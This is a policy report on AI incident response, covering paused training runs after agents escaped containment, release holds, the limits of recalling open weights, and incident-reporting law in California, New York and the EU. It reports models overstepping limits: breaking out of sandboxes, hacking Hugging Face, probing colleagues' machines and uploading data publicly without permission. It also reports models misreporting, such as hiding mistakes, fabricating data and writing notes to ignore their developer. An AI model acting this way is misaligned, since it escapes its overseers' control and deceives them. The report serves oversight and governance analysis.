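| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour, safeguards and alignment | 28 August | Not named in the August or September posts |
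| Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | A model reached the internet on 20 September | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red teaming | 1 October | Not named in the quoted announcement of the pause |

After the July breach, OpenAI promised to make clearer who can approve a restart, so it may well have an internal rule. Publishing the approver's job title would reveal no secrets, and it would let outsiders see whether that person is also responsible for the training schedule.

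### The GPT-4o rollback

Withdrawing a product that people already use is harder than pausing a training run. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to a review OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The automated tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

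The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, the quickest way to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI had to keep the service stable during the switch.

OpenAI then changed its launch criteria. It promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and hallucination (making things up) as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an early trial for volunteers. The change to the criteria was probably more useful than the new tests, because letting testers' doubts block a launch might catch faults other than sycophancy, including ones nobody has identified yet.

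### Holds that no incident prompted

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception, before any customer had used it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model, due in October, had done worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

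The model had not harmed anyone, so the release gate worked as intended. Earlier incidents may still have helped, since the July agents had also gone far beyond their assigned tasks. In August, OpenAI had held Astra back while it strengthened the safeguards. This time it cancelled the release and turned to improving the safety of later models.

A developer may also hold back a model because of what it can do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a hand-picked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios called Anthropic the first AI company to do this with a new model.

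Anthropic went further in November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.) Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The Next Web reported that as recently as August, the company had said it did not need to slow down.

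These holds can begin before anyone suffers a breach, which is an advantage, but it is harder to judge when to end them. After the September escape, OpenAI had a specific gap to close and could test whether it had closed it. Anthropic had no particular failure to fix, so its reviewers have to decide how much improvement is enough. A minimum delay is also weak because the six weeks can pass before the security work is finished. The pause on releases is better designed in this respect because it ends when the filters improve. Anthropic can make it more convincing by publishing what it measured before and after.

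An incident also makes it harder for a company to end a hold early. Hugging Face, the press and OpenAI's own board were watching after July. If Anthropic had quietly started pretraining two weeks early, few people outside the company could have known. Publicly announcing the delay and its length reduces that problem, since breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

### Whether a developer can approve its own repairs

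OpenAI has twice judged its repairs good enough to restart work, and both times a model escaped again, about a day after the July repair and 23 days after the restart of 28 August. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. The September escape did far less damage and used a different gap. But whoever approved the August restart had a reason to want the repairs to be sufficient, because every idle week delayed the company's progress.

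The same problem affects how a company grades what its repairs miss. When OpenAI replayed the long-running model's misbehaviour, it graded every unwanted action that got past the new safeguards as low severity. In one case, without a good reason, the model explored its user's other running machines and tried to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI may be right that neither could have done much harm, but an outsider might have graded the attempted access to colleagues' machines more severely. The grade mattered because it supported the decision to restore access.

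Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but told the Science Media Centre that such decisions should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He wants independent oversight. The same argument applies to decisions to restart after a halt.

OpenAI did not investigate the July incident alone. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the breach, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. It reported in its updates on the incident that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. OpenAI announced that in November it also planned a round of security testing with Cathedral, an outside firm whose researchers would challenge its defences. These checks are worthwhile, but the outside reviewers were examining what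 had happened, and none of the announcements gives an outsider the power to approve or refuse a restart.

A more persuasive reply is that the developer can attack its own repairs harder than anyone else. It has the infrastructure, the source code and the most capable models, including some that outsiders can't use. The October account supports this, because OpenAI's own agents found serious weaknesses and the company published them. A developer that only wanted reassurance would have tested less thoroughly or withheld the results.

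Even with better testing, a developer must decide who should judge the results. At the phone company, someone other than the engineers who retrained the agent approved its return. A developer could apply the same principle by giving an outside team a few days to attack the repaired environment before the restart, and by publishing whether the team escaped. This would have added several days to an 11-day pause, a real delay but a modest one compared with the harm of a third escape. The outside team could also miss things, so its work should add to the developer's own testing rather than replace it.

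### Whether tests built from the last incident miss the next one

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws in an internal server for software packages. In September, an agent escaped through DNS. A test that replayed the July route would have given a clean result on the morning of 20 September. After the July breach, OpenAI wrote that "future incidents may not resemble this one", and the account of its long-running model says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

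OpenAI published that account on 20 July and reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since staff regained access to the long-running model. On the same day, its responders traced the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's models. The new tests and monitor may have worked as intended in the deployment they covered, but the agents that escaped were in a cybersecurity evaluation with no reasoning monitor.

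A model can also learn to pass a test without losing the tendency that caused the incident. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem does not necessarily fix the underlying cause. In his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the long-running model and describing its failures in detail. But he argued that better monitoring and memory for instructions leave the main problem in place if the model still gets around restrictions whenever it can in order to complete its task. If he is right, a falling failure rate might mostly mean that the model has fewer opportunities to get around restrictions.

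Replaying old attacks is still worth the small effort, but a developer can also build tests around the kind of failure instead of its details. OpenAI's honeypots do this to some extent, because they check whether a model will attack the surrounding infrastructure at all, rather than whether it can still use a particular flaw. OpenAI also found that when it improved the long-running model's results on tests based on real incidents, the model behaved more safely in use. Safety in use is the right thing to measure, but the company gave no figures, and it was measuring the same model in similar work.

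Developers need to keep some tests out of training to find out whether a model has learned more than the test. If the phone company writes 300 variants of the pasted paragraph, it can train the agent on 200 and keep 100 for the gate. It should also write some attacks that use the same idea differently, such as a customer claiming that a supervisor has already agreed to a change of address. If the agent resists the 100 hidden variants but accepts the supervisor's supposed approval, it has learned to resist only that paragraph and still accepts claims without checking them when it should.

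Even good tests of this kind will miss some incidents, and then the damage depends on how soon someone notices and whether they can stop the system. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters in August that with AI "you should expect the unexpected", according to Constantin. A reviewer who takes that advice will ask what happens when a test misses something, and may reasonably approve a less thoroughly tested system that staff can switch off in a minute rather than a better-tested one that they can't.

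### Why nobody can recall open weights

OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because every copy in use ran on computers the company controlled, so restoring the old version removed the new one for everyone. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. They can later delete their own copy and ask sites such as Hugging Face to remove theirs, but they cannot delete copies that others have downloaded, and anyone who has one can pass it on.

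Most of the containment measures in the incident frameworks also stop working. The developer can't disable a tool, block a prompt, close an abusive account or pause a suspicious conversation, because none of the activity passes through its systems. It may not even learn of an incident. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want the fault will keep the old one. Users can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, so even a safeguard trained into the weights may not last.

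A flaw can cause much more harm in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because people can keep using the open-weight model after the developer withdraws it. Suppose a flaw leads to one serious misuse a day. If the developer withdraws a hosted model after five days, there will have been about five cases. If the model has open weights and people keep using it at the same rate for two years, there will be about 730, and the developer cannot change that number much by responding quickly.

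OpenAI's long-running model caused a small, harmless instance of the same problem when it made a submission on GitHub without permission. Staff quickly closed the submission, but other benchmark participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking submissions cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also picked up the idea during an outside evaluation and credited the source. The submission contained a useful training technique, but closing it quickly would not have been enough if it had contained a working attack or a stolen password.

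Supporters of open weights reply that outsiders can study the models closely, and that no single company can withdraw a tool people depend on. In July, Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model after commercial models refused to help. These are good reasons to publish many models, but they don't outweigh the inability to roll back a model that is dangerous enough to need it.

The release gate for an open-weight model has to catch problems that incident response could otherwise help contain. Reviewers should assume that someone will remove the model's refusals, and should test it without them. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, by training a version to be as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity as the company could make it. A developer can also offer the model through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. It could still withdraw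 the model if incidents occurred during that time, and reviewers could use those incidents to decide whether to publish the weights, which can't be undone.

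## What the law requires before release and after an incident

Companies wrote most of the rules on release and escalation, but three laws now add duties that governments can enforce. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with the California and New York laws.

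### What each law asks for

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Lawmakers narrowed the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, among other changes.

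New York's law changed even more. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original text barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul and the legislature agreed on a replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on 27 March 2026. The replacement copies most of California's definitions and omits the ban.

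The AI Act sets broad duties for models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how to fulfil them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Act is the only one of the three laws that directly requires adversarial testing. The two state laws require large developers to describe how they assess risk, but let them choose the tests.

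Both states define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

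| Question | California | European Union | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others | As in California, if developed, deployed or operating in the state |
| Which developers? | Anyone who trains such a model, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Providers that place such a model on the EU market | As in California |
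| What is due before release? | A published safety framework, and a transparency report by the time of release | Evaluation, adversarial testing and, under the Code, a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Which events must be reported? | Stolen weights or loss of control that causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; under the Code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | As in California |
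| To whom? | The Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under the Code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risk |
| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
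| Can an authority halt a release? | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No |

The penalties differ more than any other item in the table. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could face an EU fine of €600 million, while California could recover at most $1 million for a single violation. Both states apply these penalties only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

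### Whether anyone can refuse a release

None of the three laws requires a developer to get a safety licence before release. The Commission has the strongest power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A recall would do little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

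From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The act does not provide for the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, so the requirement only resembles a licence. The office can make rules, though, and may consider requiring more safety information. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the office's costs.

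California holds large developers to rules they write themselves. A developer's framework must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the state can penalize the developer for not following the framework. For example, OpenAI writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that it does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels. If its reviewers found that a model exceeded those levels and OpenAI released it anyway, the attorney general could sue. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

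The attorney general would also have to learn of a violation before acting on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. This is a serious weakness, although the whistleblower provisions help. The law protects employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation or a substantial danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

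California can also use laws that predate AI. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced that the state had sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July breach. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It asks for an injunction, so a judge might eventually order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which no official can do under SB 53. But lawsuits are slow, and this one began four months after the breach.

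### How an incident reopens an approval

The EU has the clearest link between incidents and release decisions. Under the Code, a developer must explain in its Model Report why a model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined, it must reassess the risks and update the report. A serious incident can provide those grounds. The developer must then reconsider its case for releasing the model as well as repair the fault, but it doesn't have to withdraw the model in the meantime.

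California and New York have no equivalent duty. Both require a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified version of a model, so an incident may lead to a new report if the developer responds with major retraining, but may not if the developer only adds a filter. Large developers must also state in their frameworks when they will update them, but they choose the triggers. New York's office may consider requiring information after a critical safety incident, and it could use that power to ask whether the original approval still holds.

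Under the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May, responding to an incident includes checking whether any law requires a report. If one does, OpenAI gathers information from the investigation and repair and sends the report by the deadline.

The framework does not specify how soon staff must ask the legal question, but they should ask it on the first day because a deadline can start before investigators know the cause. OpenAI OpCo LLC handles compliance in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited handles it in the EU, so one incident could require both companies to report different facts on different dates. The framework does not yet name a company for New York.

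OpenAI's promise to reopen a Model Report after a serious incident covers only models subject to the AI Act, which in practice includes any major model it sells in Europe. OpenAI would have little reason to keep two contradictory assessments of the same model, but a model it never released in Europe could fall outside the promise. OpenAI also reviews the whole framework at least once a year and considers incidents at other companies when it does. A breach at a competitor could lead OpenAI to change its rules even if OpenAI had no duty to report anything.

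### The theft of an unreleased model

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in revenue has offices in San Francisco and New York, sells older models in Europe and has signed the Code. It has trained a new model using more than 10²⁶ operations and is testing it in both offices. At 9:00 on Monday 1 February 2027, an alarm signals a very large transfer from the server that holds the new model's weights. At 14:00 on Wednesday, engineers confirm that a complete copy of the weights went to an unknown address. At 10:00 on Tuesday 16 February, police tell the developer that criminals used the stolen model to attack a hospital's computers and that the attack injured a patient.

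| What the developer learns | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February: a suspicious transfer | No report due | No report due | If suspicion is strong enough, a report is due by 6 February |
| 3 February: the weights are gone | No report due | No report due | A report is due by 8 February at the latest |
| 16 February: a patient was injured | A report is due by 3 March | A report is due by 10:00 on 19 February | The developer updates its earlier report |

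The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the theft of model weights. The AI Office would hear about the theft at least eight days before either state's reporting period began. California and New York require a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If the criminals had used the model to steal $900 million from a bank and nobody was hurt, the theft of the weights would probably never have to be reported in either state, because the loss is below $1 billion.

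It is unclear exactly when the European reporting period starts. A developer has to report when it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved, but on Monday morning the transfer might still turn out to be a badly labelled backup. New York's rule is more precise. Its 72 hours start when the developer either determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't extend the deadline by delaying its decision. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a word the law doesn't define.

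It is also unclear whether the European duty covers this model. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but signatories of the Code promise to protect each model throughout its life. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents. A careful developer would report anyway, because filing an unnecessary report is much less trouble than explaining later why it stayed silent.

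In both states, it is hard to determine what the theft "results in". The criminals may have used several models against the hospital, or a delay with other causes may have hurt the patient. The developer might need weeks to find out, but in New York a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period.

Both states require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But stolen weights do not count as a critical safety incident until someone has died or been hurt. So, read literally, the rule would not require the developer to warn anyone on 3 February, even if the developer had good evidence that the thieves were about to attack a hospital. After the patient's injury, the developer would have until 10:00 on 17 February to report any danger to other patients. Legislators could fix this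 by making the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable whether or not anyone has been harmed.

If the thieves had stolen the weights halfway through training, the model might not have counted as a frontier model in either state, because the developer would not yet have used 10²⁶ operations on it. Unfinished weights are less useful, but a thief with enough computers could continue the training.

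### Harm during internal testing

The law requires most public disclosures only when a developer releases a model. California and New York require a transparency report when the developer makes a model available to third parties, but giving it to an outside company mainly for testing doesn't count. A developer can therefore test a model's attacks on practice targets for months before having to publish anything about the model.

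California and New York also require large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer set another reasonable schedule, but in New York the office must agree to it. An incident during a test is reportable if it meets the definition.

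California officials said the July 2026 breach did not meet this definition, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The main reason was that the breach did too little harm, not that the models were unreleased. Nobody was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that settling for that law was a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

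In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" usefully includes some near misses. But the definition only covers conduct that threatens a third party's controls, and the early signs in OpenAI's own case were on its own servers. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal controls, but a duty to protect a server would not by itself require the developer to report that a model had taken it over.

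On 5 July, OpenAI found that someone had taken control of a server its test agents used. If the law had required OpenAI to report this within 72 hours, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the main intrusion into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The state could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, but the company would have had to explain to an outsider what the agents had done.

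The EU's exclusion for research and testing leaves a similar gap. OpenAI's framework has the same gap because it covers externally deployed models but only "in some cases" internal ones, where a model might circumvent oversight.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes further AI bills that California legislators proposed on the first day of their new session in December, including proposals for independent oversight of frontier developers. A draft federal bill that had not been formally introduced would override state laws on AI model development for three years, so Congress could remove the states' reporting rules before they cover internal tests.

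### What OpenAI discloses voluntarily

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a process for disclosing misbehaviour that no law required it to report. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the first cases:

- An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developer. OpenAI found them in 27 of the summaries the model used to keep track of its work.
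- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing historical data.
- A model searched GitHub for exposed access keys, and made up earnings figures when it could not get the real ones.
- On two occasions, models uploaded data and an image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in separate training samples used an internal software repository to exchange questions and answers.
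- Agents working together put a workbook on public hosting services, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of these cases involved a reported injury, so in California and New York only the rule on deceiving the developer could have applied. The first two come closest to meeting it, but it would be hard to argue that concealing mistakes in historical data materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The cases are still useful warnings, because another developer that reads about the 27 summaries can search its own models' summaries for the same thing the next day.

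Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice before the investigation ends. The targets apply to new cases, and the earliest of the first six cases dated from the previous October, 11 months before the announcement.

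Six business days is a demanding target for a public account, and 12 is roughly as long as the 15 calendar days California allows for a confidential one. But the process is weakest for the worst events, because a model that broke into another company would almost certainly go on the slower track, which has no stated deadline. OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on. Employees who disagree with a decision to withhold a case can appeal to senior leadership, but not to anyone outside the company. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry has no explicit disclosure standards, and that it hoped to inform future ones.

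### The case for fast mandatory reporting

A legal deadline for reporting an incident limits how long the developer at fault can delay out of embarrassment, because a launch is approaching, or in the hope that the problem turns out to be small. People outside the company may be exposed to the same danger, as Irregular's other clients may have been, and may be able to do something about it if they knew.

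act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says that, in the Commission's view, the signs leading up to an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of it, so the Commission expects providers to keep track of relevant information before anything goes wrong. A short reporting deadline encourages this, because a company with poor records can't meet it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the Code must also update their incident reports regularly and keep them for at least five years.

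Reports also help governments. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence, an approach that comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). A law that collects reports only after deaths, injuries or enormous losses will produce little evidence early enough to be of much use.

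The most common objection to early reporting is that early reports are wrong. When Hugging Face announced its breach, it did not know whose model was responsible, and a regulator who acted on a guess could have blamed the wrong company. Writing a report also takes time from the people trying to contain the damage. Both are good reasons to keep the first report short. California and New York already let developers amend a report, and California requires little more than the date, a plain description and the reason the incident qualifies, which an engineer can supply in half an hour.

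Unpatched flaws are a more serious concern, because if a model breaks out through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a public description could help attackers use the flaw before the software's maker fixes it. This is a reason to delay publication but not to keep the incident from the authorities, since both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Confidential files can still leak, however, and an agency that holds descriptions of many unfixed flaws is an attractive target. The first report should therefore name the affected product but leave out the steps of the attack until a fix is available.

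If developers had to report every action their monitors flagged, a state office could not read all the reports and might miss a serious one. A better rule would cover events in which a model leaves its test environment, takes control of a system it was not supposed to touch, or has its weights stolen. For these events, 72 hours is a reasonable limit for a short confidential report. The full account would be due a few weeks later, and a public version once the flaws are fixed.

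Companies may still fear that a prompt report will become evidence against them. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts this will hold in practice. California's complaint against OpenAI already uses the company's own account of when it learned of the breach. Legislators could bar prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report as evidence but let them prove the same facts in other ways. The developer would still be liable for the breach, but would gain nothing by reporting it late.
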